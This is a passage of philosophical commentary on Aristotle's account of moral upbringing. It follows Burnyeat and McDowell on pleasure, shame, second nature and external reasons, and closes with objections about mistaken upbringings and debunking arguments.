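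Burnyeat is explicit that she learns this by doing, not by induction from a series of instances or by an intuition. It is not obvious what doing adds. A child who only watched her sisters divide a hundred bags of fruit would learn a good deal about what her family calls fair, and might predict their verdicts better than they could. If she has still not learned for herself that sharing is just, her sisters must have got something from doing the sharing that she missed.

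### The argument from pleasure

Burnyeat thinks that what they got was pleasure. He points out how often Aristotle connects good character with enjoyment, not only in the test of II.3 but also in I.8, where he says that virtuous acts are pleasant in their own nature to people who love what is noble. The argument Burnyeat builds from these passages can be set out in five steps:

1. Virtuous acts are just, brave, temperate and so on, and all of them are noble.
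2. To learn to enjoy just acts properly is to learn to enjoy them for what they are, that is, for being just and noble.
3. Learning to enjoy just acts for being just and noble is the same as learning that they are enjoyable for their own intrinsic value, which is their justice and nobility.
4. People learn to enjoy just acts in this way by doing them.
5. So by doing just acts, people can learn for themselves that such acts have this intrinsic value.

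Burnyeat explains the connection between enjoying and learning by comparing justice with skiing. Someone who reads in a brochure that skiing is enjoyable has learned this in a weak sense, only as information. He learns it in a stronger sense by going skiing and coming to enjoy it. On his first morning he is cold and often falls over, and if he believes that it gets better, he is relying on his friends' word. By the end of the week he enjoys skiing and no longer needs anyone to tell him that it is fun. It would be artificial to say that he first began to enjoy skiing and then separately found out that it was enjoyable.

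The comparison explains why the quiet child lacks something even though she has the sort of information about sharing that the brochure gives about skiing. It also explains why the training takes years, since people can memorise a sentence in a minute but usually cannot decide to enjoy something.

The argument refers to proper enjoyment because not every pleasure counts. Burnyeat mentions people who enjoy a party because they are meeting someone important, or a journey because of the photographs they are taking. They have a good time but learn little about what is good in parties or travel. Similarly, if the girl enjoys sharing only because it gets her the loan of a kite, she has learned that sharing is a good way to get a kite, not that it is fair.

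This requirement answers the worry that any reward could make sharing pleasant. But Burnyeat does not describe in detail how a child who enjoys praise comes to enjoy fairness, so the gap Aristotle left in II.4 remains. Someone could accept that proper enjoyment teaches a person something and still wonder how anybody comes to have it. Later critics have also denied that virtuous acts are usually pleasant for learners.

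### Shame

Part of the answer is that learners spend a long time caring about acting well but often failing to. Burnyeat calls shame "the semivirtue of the learner". He relies on *Nicomachean Ethics* IV.9, where Aristotle says that shame suits the young because they live by their feelings and make many mistakes, and shame restrains them. Aristotle adds that nobody praises an older person for being prone to shame, because an older person should not be doing anything shameful.

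Suppose that at nine the girl takes the ripest plums while her cousin is out of the room. Nobody finds out, so she has no punishment to fear, but that evening she feels she has done something shabby. On Burnyeat's reading, she has some grasp of "the that", or she would have nothing to be ashamed of. But she took the plums, so she is not yet just. Still, her shame puts her ahead of the majority in X.9, who refrain from bad acts only because they fear punishment.

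Aristotle describes shame less favourably. In a passage that Raymond quotes in his study of shame, Aristotle says that it is more like a feeling than a settled disposition, and reports that it is defined as a kind of fear of disrepute. It affects the body much as fear does, since people blush when they are ashamed and turn pale when they fear death. If shame is no more than this, the girl may be imagining what her aunt would say without having any view of her own about what she did.

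Aristotle also says in IV.9 that it makes no difference whether an act is truly disgraceful or people only think it is, because nobody should do either. This is sensible advice to the young, but it means that a learner can feel the right amount of shame without being able to distinguish a real wrong from a breach of local custom. A girl whose family thought it disgraceful to eat with servants would feel ashamed of doing that too. Her shame shows that she has internalised some standard, but it is weaker evidence that the standard is correct.

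### Three kinds of value and their timing

Burnyeat suggests that people come to care about Aristotle's three objects of choice, the noble, the advantageous and the pleasant, at different times. Children pursue pleasure from birth, as animals do. They come to care about the noble if they have a good upbringing. With mature reflection, they come to care about the advantageous, by which Burnyeat means what is good for a person over her life as a whole. People have different desires and feelings for each kind of value, and they keep the earlier ones when they develop the later ones.

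This lets Burnyeat explain incontinence without denying, as a defender of the Socratic view had to, that the brother who eats the plums really sees what his sister sees. The brother has learned that sharing is noble, and may even enjoy it most days. But he liked plums for years before anyone taught him to like fairness, and his upbringing did not bring the older desire into line with the newer one.

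Burnyeat thinks it is more pressing to ask why some people resist temptation than to ask, as philosophers usually do, how anyone can give in to it when he knows better. If everyone starts with strong appetites and acquires other values slowly, we should expect conflict, and we have to explain how some people become continent or fully virtuous. This approach is attractive, but while it explains why the brother has a conflict, it doesn't explain why he gave in this afternoon after resisting yesterday. Aristotle separately discusses what happens to a person's knowledge at such moments in Book VII.

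Aristotle compares the incontinent person to beginners who can recite what they have learned but do not yet know it, because it has to grow into them, which takes time (1147a21–22). Burnyeat (1981) takes the beginners to be on the way to making what is knowable by nature knowable to themselves. A student who has memorised a proof is in this position until she can see for herself that it works. The comparison suits some incontinent people better than others. It fits the brother well if he is only repeating his father's words, "sharing is just", while he eats, but less well if he sincerely means them and is very hungry.

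In a fully virtuous person the three kinds of value, the noble, the good and the pleasant, agree. Burnyeat cites a definition from Aristotle's *Rhetoric* that says the noble is what is good and is pleasant because it is good. The virtuous person most enjoys what she knows to be good, so nothing tempts her as much as the temperate or brave act itself. She would rather share the plums, whereas a continent person has to make an effort to keep away from them.

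### Who the lectures are for

In I.3 Aristotle says the young are not suitable students of his subject, because they have little experience of life and follow their feelings. He adds that a person can be young in character at any age. On Burnyeat's reading, Aristotle is addressing a listener who "already wants and enjoys virtuous action" and needs to see this part of his life in a deeper perspective. Lecturing on virtue only to people who already care about it might seem as unhelpful as a doctor treating only the healthy, but Burnyeat replies that Aristotle is not trying to convert anybody.

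The restriction follows from the argument about pleasure. If a person learns that just acts have value by coming to enjoy them, a lecturer cannot teach this to someone who has never enjoyed one. The listener may believe the lecturer who says that sharing is noble, but to learn it for himself he has to share and come to enjoy it.

The lectures add "the because", an explanation of why an act is noble. Burnyeat argues that Aristotle is mainly interested in teaching as "explanatory illumination", which can help people understand what they already know. For example, a woman who knows that she ought to share with her cousin might learn that people can live well only in communities, and that a community needs its members to respect each other's fair claims. Sorabji likewise says that the pupil acquires a fuller and clearer conception of the good life, grounded in a discussion of human nature.

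This explanation brings her separate judgments under one idea of the good, so she can see how fairness relates to courage and how both relate to her own happiness. Burnyeat thinks this gives her a new and more reflective motive for acting well, and that this is why Aristotle can say that the purpose of studying ethics is action. She may also change her mind about particular cases. Burnyeat says that only an understanding of "the because" can complete the correction of her perception of "the that". For example, if fairness matters because of what people need to live together, she may notice that the servant's child has a claim to the plums too, although nobody in her family ever offered him any.

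### Does enjoying something show that it is worth enjoying?

The five-step argument depends most on the claim that learning to enjoy just acts for their justice is the same as learning that they have intrinsic value. The skiing example supports this claim less than it seems to. When the skier learns that skiing is enjoyable, he learns that he can enjoy it. His sister may spend a week on the same slopes and hate it, and nobody would say that she had failed to notice a fact about skiing. The argument about justice needs "enjoyable" to mean that just acts deserve to be enjoyed, but a person can discover that she enjoys something without discovering that it deserves to be enjoyed.

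The word "learn" can obscure this difference, because people can only learn what is true. For example, a boy grows up in a family that has kept up a feud for three generations. His uncles tell him that it is noble to burn the neighbours' barns, and he believes them. The first time, he is frightened and feels sick. By the age of twenty he enjoys it as revenge, which he has come to think is a fine thing, and his pleasure does not depend on loot or on his uncles' praise. If we describe only what happened inside him, he has developed in the same way as the girl. We would not say he had learned that burning barns is noble, because it isn't, but we cannot tell that from his pleasure.

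Burnyeat asks how practice could lead to knowledge if there is something to know. His central sentence is a long conditional, which concludes cautiously that "perhaps we can give intelligible sense to the thesis that practice leads to knowledge". In the same passage he says that, to understand and appreciate the value of just acts, "I must learn for myself to enjoy them". This makes enjoyment necessary for appreciating their value, but not sufficient, and he does not say that enjoyment proves anything is valuable. The boy in the feud is therefore not a counterexample.

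Even the claim that enjoyment is necessary is open to doubt. A judge might never have taken the slightest pleasure in a fair verdict, yet reach fair verdicts reliably and be able to tell when a colleague has not. It seems hard to deny that she knows which verdicts are just. Burnyeat could reply that she knows it without having taken it to heart, as someone with no ear for music might know from careful study which performances are good. That reply is reasonable, but it suggests that pleasure adds something closer to appreciation than to knowledge that something is so.

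Matthen's *Art, Pleasure, and Value* distinguishes subjectivists about art, who hold that a work is good because people enjoy it, from objectivists, who hold that people admire it because it is good. A subjectivist about justice could accept that the girl enjoys sharing for its own sake and say that the value of sharing consists in such enjoyment. But it would be strange for her to believe this. She enjoys sharing because it is fair to her cousin, and she does not think that his claim to the plums began when she started to enjoy handing them over. The subjectivist has to say that she is mistaken about her own pleasure, and the skiing comparison gives no reason to think either that she is or that she isn't.

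Burnyeat reports Aristotle's own reply, which is that lovers of the noble enjoy what is pleasant by nature (1099a13). On this view, the boy in the feud enjoys something only because his upbringing distorted him, while the girl enjoys something suited to human beings as such. If this is true, it separates the two cases, but it is a claim about human nature, and neither the boy nor the girl could establish it by attending to how much they enjoy what they do.

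The natural place to look for a test is therefore "the because". Annas (2023) writes that people learn the virtues from those in their culture who already have them, and that once they are old enough to reflect, they can ask whether what they learned really aims at the good or is merely conventional, or even deeply misguided. She takes the good to be a flourishing human life. Burnyeat leaves room for such reflection when he says that understanding corrects a person's perception of what is noble. He even describes "the that" at one point as something a person knows "or believes", which allows that some of it may need correcting.

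But on his reading, Aristotle's explanations start from what the well-brought-up student already accepts. The boy in the feud would also come to the lecture with firm views about what is noble, enjoy acting on them, and feel as well prepared as anyone in the room. Burnyeat can say that the boy is less well prepared because his starting points are false. The girl's starting points are true if Aristotle is right about justice, and she may well know that they are. Burnyeat explains how she could have learned this through a good upbringing, but not how she could find out that her upbringing was good.

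## McDowell on upbringing as second nature, 1978–1998

John McDowell adopted Burnyeat's account of how children come to know what is noble, but did not think it needed a test from outside ethics to complete it. He defended this position in stages over twenty years. He first argued that a person who sees what a situation requires may need no separate desire to move her to act. He later addressed the worry that the natural world cannot contain requirements that anyone could see.

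### A desire that follows from seeing

McDowell's *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (1978) is a reply to the philosopher Philippa Foot. A hypothetical imperative applies to people only if they want something, as "leave by six" applies to someone who wants to catch the last train, while a categorical imperative applies whatever they want. Foot had argued in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) that Kant had not established that moral judgments are categorical, although most philosophers thought he had.

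*Categorical Moral Requirements* (Bakhurst 2022) explains Foot's argument using examples from games and etiquette. The rule that defines checkmate does not mention anyone's desires, so it looks categorical, but it gives reasons only to people who are playing chess. Foot thought that moral reasons similarly depend on people's deep concerns. If she is right, the woman who shares her plums has a reason to share because she cares about fairness, and her upbringing gave her that reason by giving her that concern.

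McDowell borrows one reply from D. Z. Phillips, that people can give up chess or resign from a club, but nobody can resign from morality. This describes how people ordinarily think about moral requirements, but Foot could say they are mistaken. McDowell also needed to explain how a requirement could move someone without relying on a desire she happened to have.

McDowell accepts that the woman who shares her plums with her cousin wants to share them, but he asks how that desire explains her act. On the Humean view, she believes that her cousin has no plums and separately wants people to have their fair share, and neither state would have moved her without the other. McDowell thinks the desire need not come first, and he draws on Thomas Nagel's work on prudence. Suppose a man has a tooth filled because he sees that it will otherwise ache next month. We can say that he wants to avoid the pain,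 but only because we can see that the prospect of pain persuaded him. He did not need to have the desire already for the prospect to matter to him. In the same way, the woman's view of her cousin's situation may be enough to show what she saw in sharing. Saying that she wanted to share would then only repeat that this view moved her.

This argument shows that pointing out that people want to do what they do doesn't establish an independent desire, since both sides expect that. It doesn't refute the Humean. Evidence like Sinhababu's, about what pleases people and catches their attention, might still show that a desire was there before the judgment and helped to produce it.

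McDowell also holds that when one person sees a reason and another is unmoved, the unmoved person has missed something. Non-cognitivists, who hold that moral judgments express attitudes and not beliefs, usually say that the two might agree on all the facts and differ only in how they feel about them. McDowell's example is a remark that people make to someone who has been tactless: "You don't know what it means that someone is shy and sensitive." The tactless man may know that his guest is shy, but he lacks the way of seeing shyness that would have led him to change the subject.

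McDowell compares correcting this man with helping someone who hears jazz as uncoordinated noise. One can play him a simpler piece first, or tell him to follow the bass. No proof will make him hear the music, and McDowell doesn't call him irrational if he still hears only noise. Nor does he call people irrational for missing a moral reason. He and Foot therefore agree that someone can be indifferent to morality without any failure of logic, but they disagree about whether such a person has missed a reason.

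### Clouded sight and silenced reasons

If seeing what the situation requires is enough to move the woman, it should also move her brother, yet he eats the plums. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell answers with a suggestion he finds in Aristotle. The brother does, in a way, perceive what his sister perceives, so he has not overlooked the need to share, but his appetite clouds his appreciation of it. He differs from his sister because his perception is an imperfect version of hers, not because she has something in addition to her perception that he lacks.

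McDowell agrees that people often judge with perfect clarity that one reason is better than another and still act on the worse one. Many philosophers would raise this as an objection, but he thinks it misses Aristotle's point, because Aristotle finds continence just as puzzling as incontinence. If a brave man weighed the danger of standing his ground against the value of doing so, and found the value slightly greater, it would be reasonable for him to feel an inclination to run away in proportion to the danger. He would then be hard to tell apart from the merely continent man, who has to overcome such an inclination, yet Aristotle thinks that only the brave man is virtuous.

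McDowell answers that the virtuous person does not weigh reasons at all once he has seen what to do. The size of the risk matters earlier, because courage does not require people to die for something trivial. But once he sees that courage requires him to stay, his reason for staying *silences* the others, and he no longer sees the risk to his life as any reason to leave. The continent person, who stays but has to struggle, must therefore see the situation a little differently.

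The account fits the girl's progress from self-control at nine to justice at thirty, but it is harder to accept as a description of good people in general. A woman who gives up her only free evening to sit with a sick neighbour might regret missing a concert, and this doesn't seem to show that she sees the neighbour's need less clearly than she should. McDowell says in a note that his discussion of incontinence shows only that we should not reject the identification of virtue with knowledge out of hand.

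### The missing desire

The objector in *Virtue and Reason* thinks the woman deduces what to do from a general principle, such as "share fairly", and a plain observation, such as "my cousin has no plums". On this view, only the observation is knowledge, and what we call her knowledge of the principle is really a desire.

McDowell argues that no reasonably adult moral outlook fits into a set of principles. However carefully someone wrote down her rules, she would meet cases in which applying them mechanically struck her as wrong, and not necessarily because she had changed her mind. McDowell uses Wittgenstein's discussion of rules to answer philosophers who are tempted to think that she can't judge consistently from one case to the next without a rule. He argues that this standard is too strict even for arithmetic. A pupil who has learned to add two might write 996, 998, 1000, and then 1004,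 1008, even though everything he did up to 1000 was consistent with the rule as we understand it. We are right to be confident that ordinary pupils won't do this, but our confidence rests on a shared human sense of what is similar to what, rather than on any mechanism we have observed inside them.

Moral teaching relies on the same thing. A pupil sees what to do in a few cases, hears a little about why, and then goes on to new cases without further help. McDowell finds this remarkable, but he thinks it would be even more so if the pupil had guessed a universal formula that her teachers couldn't state. He thinks it better to say that, given a common human nature and a shared way of life, this kind of instruction can alter and enrich a person's sensitivity to similarities between situations. For example, the father's question about the hungry cousin helped the girl see that this cousin differed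 from the others in a way that mattered. The paper contains little else about upbringing, and McDowell admits that he has hardly discussed how people acquire virtue.

His argument against a separate desire depends on this point about rules. Suppose a man misses a party he was looking forward to because a friend is in trouble and would welcome company. His concern for his friends, together with his awareness of the trouble, seems to explain what he does. But the same explanation would fit a man who went to his friend even though he thought he ought to be somewhere else. To understand the first man's act as virtuous, we have to know why he acted on this concern rather than on others he might have had that evening. McDowell answers that the friend's trouble struck him as the *salient* fact, the one that mattered.

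The objector will want to divide this perception into a bare awareness that the friend is in trouble and a desire. McDowell asks which desire it could be. It cannot be concern for friends, since both men had that. It might be the virtuous man's whole conception of how to live, which moves him to act and explains why he put his friend first. But nobody can write that conception down as a set of principles. The only way to say what it is a desire *for* is to describe how he sees one situation after another, so the objector cannot identify it first and then use it to explain how he sees them. Hunger is different, because anyone can understand what a hungry man wants, and why it makes sense for him to go to the kitchen, without sharing his view of anything.

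A Humean could accept much of this and still resist the conclusion. Even if we can't describe a desire without mentioning how a person sees things, the desire might still be a distinct state that causes her to see them that way. A mother's love for her son may have no description apart from the many ways she attends to him, but it would be odd to infer that the love was only a kind of attention. McDowell has shown that the desire behind virtue, if there is one, is not like hunger. This matters because the rival account of upbringing becomes less plausible if it has to treat fairness as one more appetite.

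At the end of the paper, McDowell mentions a subtler opponent, who no longer tries to divide the perception in two. She says that people see these requirements only because their upbringing could get them to care about certain things, and that what they see is therefore not part of an independent reality. McDowell says he can't deal with her properly there, and suspects she has too much respect for science as the measure of what is real.

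### Finding room for reasons in nature

McDowell takes up that suspicion in *Mind and World* (1994), a book mainly about how thought and experience can concern the world. He borrows the phrase "space of reasons" from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, meaning the relations in which one thing justifies another. A law about falling bodies helps explain what caused a plum to fall. But when we ask why the woman gave hers away, we usually want to know what she saw in doing it, and we can't use a law of nature to judge whether her answer is a good one or a bad one.

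According to Wright (1996), in *Human Nature*, McDowell's target is a picture that treats the descriptions of modern physical science as an account of what nature essentially is. On this picture, nature is a realm of law without purpose or meaning. That makes it hard to find a place in nature for creatures who respond to reasons, although human beings are plainly animals and part of nature. The subtler opponent of 1979 also draws her argument from this picture, since no description a physicist could give would include a requirement to share plums.

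One response, which McDowell calls *bald naturalism*, accepts that nature is what the natural sciences describe and tries to fit whatever is genuine in talk of reasons into that description. In the plums example, it would use the woman's history of praise and repetition, and the brain mechanisms these altered, to explain her sense that sharing is just. McDowell thinks this fails because understanding something through reasons is too unlike understanding it scientifically. In his replies to a Münster colloquium, published in *Reason and Nature* (Willaschek 2000), he later grants that he had considered only a deterministic materialism that was perhaps a straw man, but he still believes a more sophisticated version would fail.

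*Rampant platonism*, at the other extreme, holds that the structure of reasons exists independently of anything human and that we are simply lucky to be able to detect it. On this view, training would reveal reasons in a very strong sense, but it is hard to see how praise over a bag of plums could put a child in touch with something so remote from human life.

McDowell thinks Aristotle shows a way between the two. In Lecture IV, he describes ethical upbringing as a process in which a child acquires habits of thought and action that become second nature, and through which she comes to notice demands she could not have noticed before. The process is natural in that it is how human beings ordinarily grow up. He then extends the account from ethics to every kind of reason, and speaks of "having one's eyes opened to reasons at large by acquiring a second nature". He calls this *Bildung*, a German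 word for education or formation that covers the whole way a culture shapes a person. Learning a first language is the central case, because a child who has learned to talk can give reasons for what she thinks when asked.

If this is right, reasons are natural even though they don't appear in physics, which describes only some of what is natural. In the Münster replies, McDowell compares learning to respond to reasons with the bodily changes of puberty, since both are part of normal human maturation and neither is spooky.

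McDowell insists that his appeal to second nature is a reminder, in Wittgenstein's sense, and not a theory. Schuringa (2022), in *Second Nature, Phronēsis, and Ethical Outlooks*, explains that such a reminder renews our acquaintance with an ordinary feature of our lives. Everybody knows that children receive a moral education and that its results become second nature to them. A philosopher who wonders how reasons could exist in nature has overlooked this fact, and once she recalls it she should no longer feel that she needs an answer. McDowell therefore declines to explain how the events in an upbringing connect with the laws of nature. He had written in *Mind and World* that our natural endowment gives the space of reasons enough of a "foothold" in the realm of law, but at Münster he said he regretted the remark because it seemed to promise such an explanation.

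If McDowell is right about nature, his reminder defeats the argument that upbringing *couldn't* reveal reasons because nature contains none. But it is not evidence that upbringing does reveal them. McDowell draws the same distinction about an earlier paper, in which he compared values with colours. He says in Willaschek's volume that he meant only to remove one supposed obstacle to the view that moral judgments can be true, and that establishing that view would take more. He also points out that rolling over on command can be second nature to a dog, and nobody thinks the dog has discovered a reason to roll over.

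McDowell's rejection of rampant platonism affects what he means by saying that a reason was already there. The girl's cousin had a claim to some of the plums when she was four, whether or not she could see it, and in this respect McDowell is a realist. But he does not think such claims belong to a reality laid out independently of human beings. He thinks we can't understand these reasons without understanding the human capacities that detect them, or understand the capacities without the reasons. So the girl's training reveals a reason that existed before she was trained, but that is not wholly independent of human ways of life. A critic may suspect that McDowell is still treating reasons as projections of human attitudes. He answers that the critic assumes either the reasons or the capacities must come first.

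### The wolf that can ask why

In *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995), written for a volume on Foot's work, McDowell argues that an appeal to human needs could not give the boy from the feuding family what he lacked. On the view McDowell rejects, human beings need virtues such as justice and courage in something like the way wolves need to hunt together. This is a more obvious way to connect ethics with nature, and it seems to let the boy check what he had learned against something other than his own enjoyment.

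McDowell imagines a wolf that acquires reason. Other wolves join the hunt because that is what wolves do, without considering whether to. The rational wolf feels the same impulse but can step back from it and consider alternatives, such as trotting along at the rear while the others bring down the deer and still taking a share of the meat. So it asks why it should do its part.

One might tell a wolf that wolves need to cooperate in hunting. McDowell first points out that this answer is logically weak because general statements about a species allow for exceptions. Human beings have thirty-two teeth, but it doesn't follow that any particular man has thirty-two. Nor does it follow from what wolves need that this wolf needs to work hard today. If the rest of the pack is strong, it may eat very well without doing so.

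Even if the inference were valid, a deeper problem would remain. A creature that can step back from an impulse can also step back from a fact about its species. The wolf could accept everything in the natural history of wolves and still ask why *it* should live as wolves characteristically do. Before it could reason, its nature settled how it behaved, but now it has to decide what to do about the inclination and information its nature gives it.

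McDowell thinks such facts can still matter. He describes a second rational wolf, raised in a tradition where doing one's part in the hunt is admired and thought worthwhile for its own sake. To this wolf, idling at the back looks shabby, and it needs no further reason to run with the others. If it one day wonders whether its elders taught it to value something real, the fact that wolves depend on cooperation may well reassure it. The same fact would not persuade the first wolf, which never learned to value cooperation in this way, and McDowell says it would not be irrational for that wolf to remain unconvinced.

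So upbringing gave the second wolf a trained practical intellect, which takes some facts and not others as reasons. Natural history could not supply this, because it could only add another fact about wolves. Schuringa quotes McDowell's description of this training as "a specific shaping of practical *logos*", where *logos* means reason. The shaping has to be specific because McDowell does not share the view, which he attributes to Kant, that the bare form of rationality could be enough to determine what anyone should do. Two wolves can be equally logical and still disagree about whether it matters to pull one's weight.

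The same holds for the explanation that people can live well only in communities whose members respect each other's fair claims. To the woman who already cares about fairness, this explains why it deserves so much of her attention. Her counterpart, who grew up learning to hold on to what she has, might agree with every word and conclude that she is lucky other people are so fair. So Aristotle's claim that lovers of the noble enjoy what is pleasant by nature can't serve as an outside test either. McDowell does not think Aristotle meant it to. At Münster he explicitly rejected readings on which the virtuous person gets things right because virtue is more in line with nature than vice is.

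The argument is persuasive against anyone who hopes to derive a reason directly from a fact about the species, but it seems to apply to upbringing too. A wolf that can step back from its instincts can surely step back from its elders' teaching and ask why it should follow it. McDowell accepts this but denies that the wolf can doubt everything it has learned at once. He borrows Otto Neurath's image of sailors who have to repair their ship at sea.

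McDowell also accepts the awkward consequence that any second nature of this kind, not only virtue, will seem to its possessor to have opened his eyes to reasons. The boy in the feud sees the neighbours' barn as something he ought to burn, just as the girl sees that her cousin ought to have some plums. According to *Two Sorts of Naturalism*, virtue differs in that the reasons the virtuous person seems to see really are reasons. In the Münster replies, McDowell adds that a vice is just as much second nature as a virtue, so what makes a virtue a virtue must be the content of its possessor's way of seeing situations.

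Schuringa argues that McDowell uses "second nature" in two senses without distinguishing them. In the first, it is practical wisdom itself, which gets things right and has no rivals. In the second, it is one of several outlooks that different cultures might instil. McDowell's claim that acquiring a second nature opens a person's eyes to reasons is true by definition in the first sense and often false in the second. To know whether her own upbringing revealed any reasons to her, a person therefore has to ask which kind of second nature she acquired.

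### Arriving at correct deliberation

McDowell still had to answer Williams, who thought that a person has a reason only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from motivations he already has. McDowell's *Might There Be External Reasons?* (1995) concedes several points to Williams. It accepts that if a man has an external reason to return a dropped wallet, he had that reason before he cared about it. It also accepts that if he comes to believe in this reason, the belief must be able to move him, and that he must come to believe it because he is now considering the matter correctly, since otherwise he would merely have changed his mind. Williams infers that correct deliberation must have led him to the belief, which is impossible if none of his existing motivations leads there.

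McDowell rejects only this last step. The man has to come to deliberate correctly, but he need not get there by deliberating correctly. McDowell mentions conversion as one possible way. Suppose the man loses his own wallet abroad, spends a miserable night in a railway station, and afterwards can't look at a lost wallet without thinking of its owner. The night changed him, but he did not reason his way from his old motivations to this new concern, and the same night might instead have made him more determined to look after himself. Yet he may now be right about something he used to get wrong, and how he came to his view doesn't settle whether it is correct.

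Most people acquire ethical concerns through upbringing. A four-year-old girl who craved plums and liked praise could not have reasoned her way from those motives to a concern for fairness, however clearly she thought. Her parents had to change the motives she started from. McDowell says that habituation into ways of behaving is bound up with learning related ways of thinking, so a child acquires a way of seeing things and a set of practical concerns together. On his view, the girl's parents showed her a reason to be fair by giving her a new motive. Unlike Williams, McDowell can say that she already had this reason at four and has since learned to respond to it.

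He can say this, however, only if what she learned is correct, as he acknowledges. In his view, saying that someone had a proper upbringing and saying that she considers matters correctly express the same assessment, and anyone who makes it may have to defend it by ethical argument. We therefore cannot first establish that the upbringing was proper and then use that as evidence for the views it produced.

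Williams also suspected that external reason statements are a sort of bluff, in which the speaker tries to make the man with the wallet look irrational when he is only unkind. McDowell gives up the charge of irrationality, as he had in 1978. This makes it harder to say what his claim that the man has a reason adds to the criticisms Williams already allows. McDowell answers by comparing practical reasoning with logic. Logicians do not find out what follows from what by studying how people infer, and he thinks the standard for good practical reasoning should not depend on what a particular man happens to care about either.

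The comparison is helpful but incomplete. Williams also allows that deliberation can correct people, since he denies that the man who mistakes petrol for gin has any reason to drink it. But the correction is to the man's beliefs about the glass, by a standard he accepts because he wants gin. McDowell needs a standard for criticising the wants themselves, and the man with the wallet may not accept it. Williams replied in the same volume, but the two did not reach agreement.

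### How far he follows Burnyeat

McDowell's account of moral education relies on Burnyeat's reading of the second book of the *Ethics*, a debt that Schuringa notes McDowell acknowledges. The phrase "second nature" also appears in Burnyeat's translation of Aristotle's remark about beginners who can recite what they have not yet made their own. McDowell takes from Burnyeat the idea that a well-habituated person has "the that", and he describes her tendency to admire noble acts and delight in them as second nature to her. Both also think that a good upbringing develops desires and understanding together.

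Burnyeat and McDowell differ over how much upbringing achieves. Burnyeat's learner has "the that" but not yet practical wisdom. McDowell writes in *Mind and World* that since forming a person's character also shapes her practical intellect, "practical wisdom is second nature to its possessors", which leaves less for later lectures to add. In *Some Issues in Aristotle's Moral Psychology* (1998), he treats "the because" as a reflective grasp of how the values a person already accepts fit together, and he denies that she needs any foundation outside them. Burnyeat's lecturer also begins from what his students accept, but he has a theory of the human good to offer them. McDowell deliberately gives up the hope that such a theory could correct them from outside the views they already hold.

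Burnyeat and McDowell also explain the brother differently. For Burnyeat, the brother's untrained appetite need not affect what he sees, but McDowell has to say that it does. Burnyeat's explanation is easier to believe of someone who says, while still eating, that he knows he is being unfair. McDowell needs the less natural explanation because he identifies virtue with a way of seeing, whereas Burnyeat never claims that grasping what is noble is enough to produce the act.

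McDowell has less difficulty with the judge who gives fair verdicts and takes no pleasure in them, because he doesn't mention enjoyment in the argument of *Virtue and Reason*. If the judge sees that the weaker party has the better case, and this silences any thought of pleasing the stronger one, she seems to have everything that McDowell's kind person has.

The largest difference between them is that Burnyeat offered a cautious reading of Aristotle, while McDowell asserts in his own name that ethical upbringing can make people aware of real requirements. McDowell also uses ethical upbringing as a model for how human beings come to respond to reasons of every kind. He does not support his stronger claim with a closer account of children. He says that habits of action and ways of thinking develop together, but he does not describe the years when a child has the habit of sharing but not yet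 the way of thinking that goes with it.

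## Objections to McDowell: mistaken upbringings and the missing independent test

McDowell accepts that anyone who has had a thorough upbringing will seem to herself to have learned to recognize real ethical reasons. His critics ask how anyone could tell which upbringings actually teach this.

Suppose the boy from the feuding family is now thirty and has moved to a town where nobody knows his uncles. At a wedding, a drunken guest calls his dead father a thief. The man sees an insult that he must answer. His friend, whose parents taught her to forgive, sees a drunk who will be ashamed in the morning and a remark that the man should let pass.

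McDowell's description of the virtuous person fits both of them surprisingly well. Neither is applying a rule. The man can tell an insult from rough teasing in cases his uncles never discussed, and he knows that a fool's remark calls for a milder response than a rival's. Once he has seen what the remark calls for, prison no longer strikes him as a reason to stay in his chair, so he does not weigh the risk of it against his father's name. He thinks his friend is blind to what a son owes his father, while she thinks he can't see the state the guest is in.

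Johannes Klaus Kipf and Frank Köhler put a similar case to McDowell in Willaschek's volume. A widow in India wants to die on her husband's funeral pyre, and a British officer wants to stop her. Each is virtuous by the standards of their own community. Kipf and Köhler ask whether there is one moral fact here, which the widow, the officer or both must be getting wrong, or a separate fact for each culture. McDowell replies that facts cannot be incompatible, so if the two views really contradict each other, at most one is correct. So the man and his friend can't both be right about whether he should let the remark pass.

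The difference can't lie in how their families taught them, since both families used praise, example and repetition. It also can't lie in whether the people around them agree with them. The man's uncles all agree with him, but that doesn't make him right. Cadilha points out that McDowell refuses to ground ethics in what a community accepts, and calls it "intolerable" to suppose that how things are depends on the community endorsing the judgement that they are that way.

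### What a chemist can do for a wine taster

A wine taster's training resembles an ethical upbringing. An apprentice sips hundreds of wines beside an expert, who tells her which are sweeter and which are more acidic. At first they taste much the same to her. After a few years she can say at once that one wine has more sugar than another, though she may not be able to explain how she knows.

A chemist can then measure the sugar without needing a trained palate, so his results could show that the expert had taught her badly, and even that all the expert's pupils make the same mistake. Nobody has an instrument that could show the man at the wedding that his uncles taught him badly.

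The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because the chemist can check only some of what the taster says. He can confirm that a wine is sweet but not that it is elegant, so she has to rely on other tasters for that. Similarly, a blood test could settle how drunk the guest was, but the man and his friend might accept the result and still disagree about what to do.

Other respectable subjects also lack an independent test. The only way to check a mathematical proof is to do more mathematics, and few people conclude that mathematicians have nothing to get right. But mathematicians who grew up in different countries generally agree about which proofs are valid, whereas people from different families disagree about revenge. The lack of an independent test matters much more when the people trained to judge disagree.

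### The debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to undermine a conviction by explaining how people came to hold it. Applied to the man at the wedding, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The man is convinced that he ought to avenge insults because his uncles brought him up to think so.
2. This upbringing would have produced the conviction whether or not it was true.
3. If a process would have produced a conviction whether or not it was true, the fact that someone has acquired the conviction in this way is no evidence that it is true.
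4. So the fact that the man has this conviction is no evidence that he ought to avenge insults.

The same argument applies to his friend's conviction that people should forgive. It doesn't show that either conviction is false, but it is better than the simple complaint that training caused their outlooks, because it doesn't also discredit reading. The adults who taught the girl to read would not have taught her to see the word "plum" if the page had said "pear".

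The second premise is hard to interpret because, if it is wrong to break a guest's jaw over a drunken remark, it is difficult to imagine that act being right while everything else stays the same. A defender of the argument can avoid this problem by comparing families. One family teaches its children that they must avenge insults, and another uses the same methods to teach its children that they must forgive them. At least one of these convictions is false, so the methods alone are not a reliable guide to the truth about revenge.

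McDowell's account of upbringing commits him to rejecting the second premise when the upbringing was good. If the friend was well brought up, her parents could see what was wrong with revenge and taught her to forgive for that reason, so they would have taught her something different if there had been nothing wrong with it. If we describe her childhood only as praise and repetition, we leave out that reason, and it then seems that her childhood could have produced almost any conviction. McDowell can still accept the premise about the man, because his uncles passed on a mistake.

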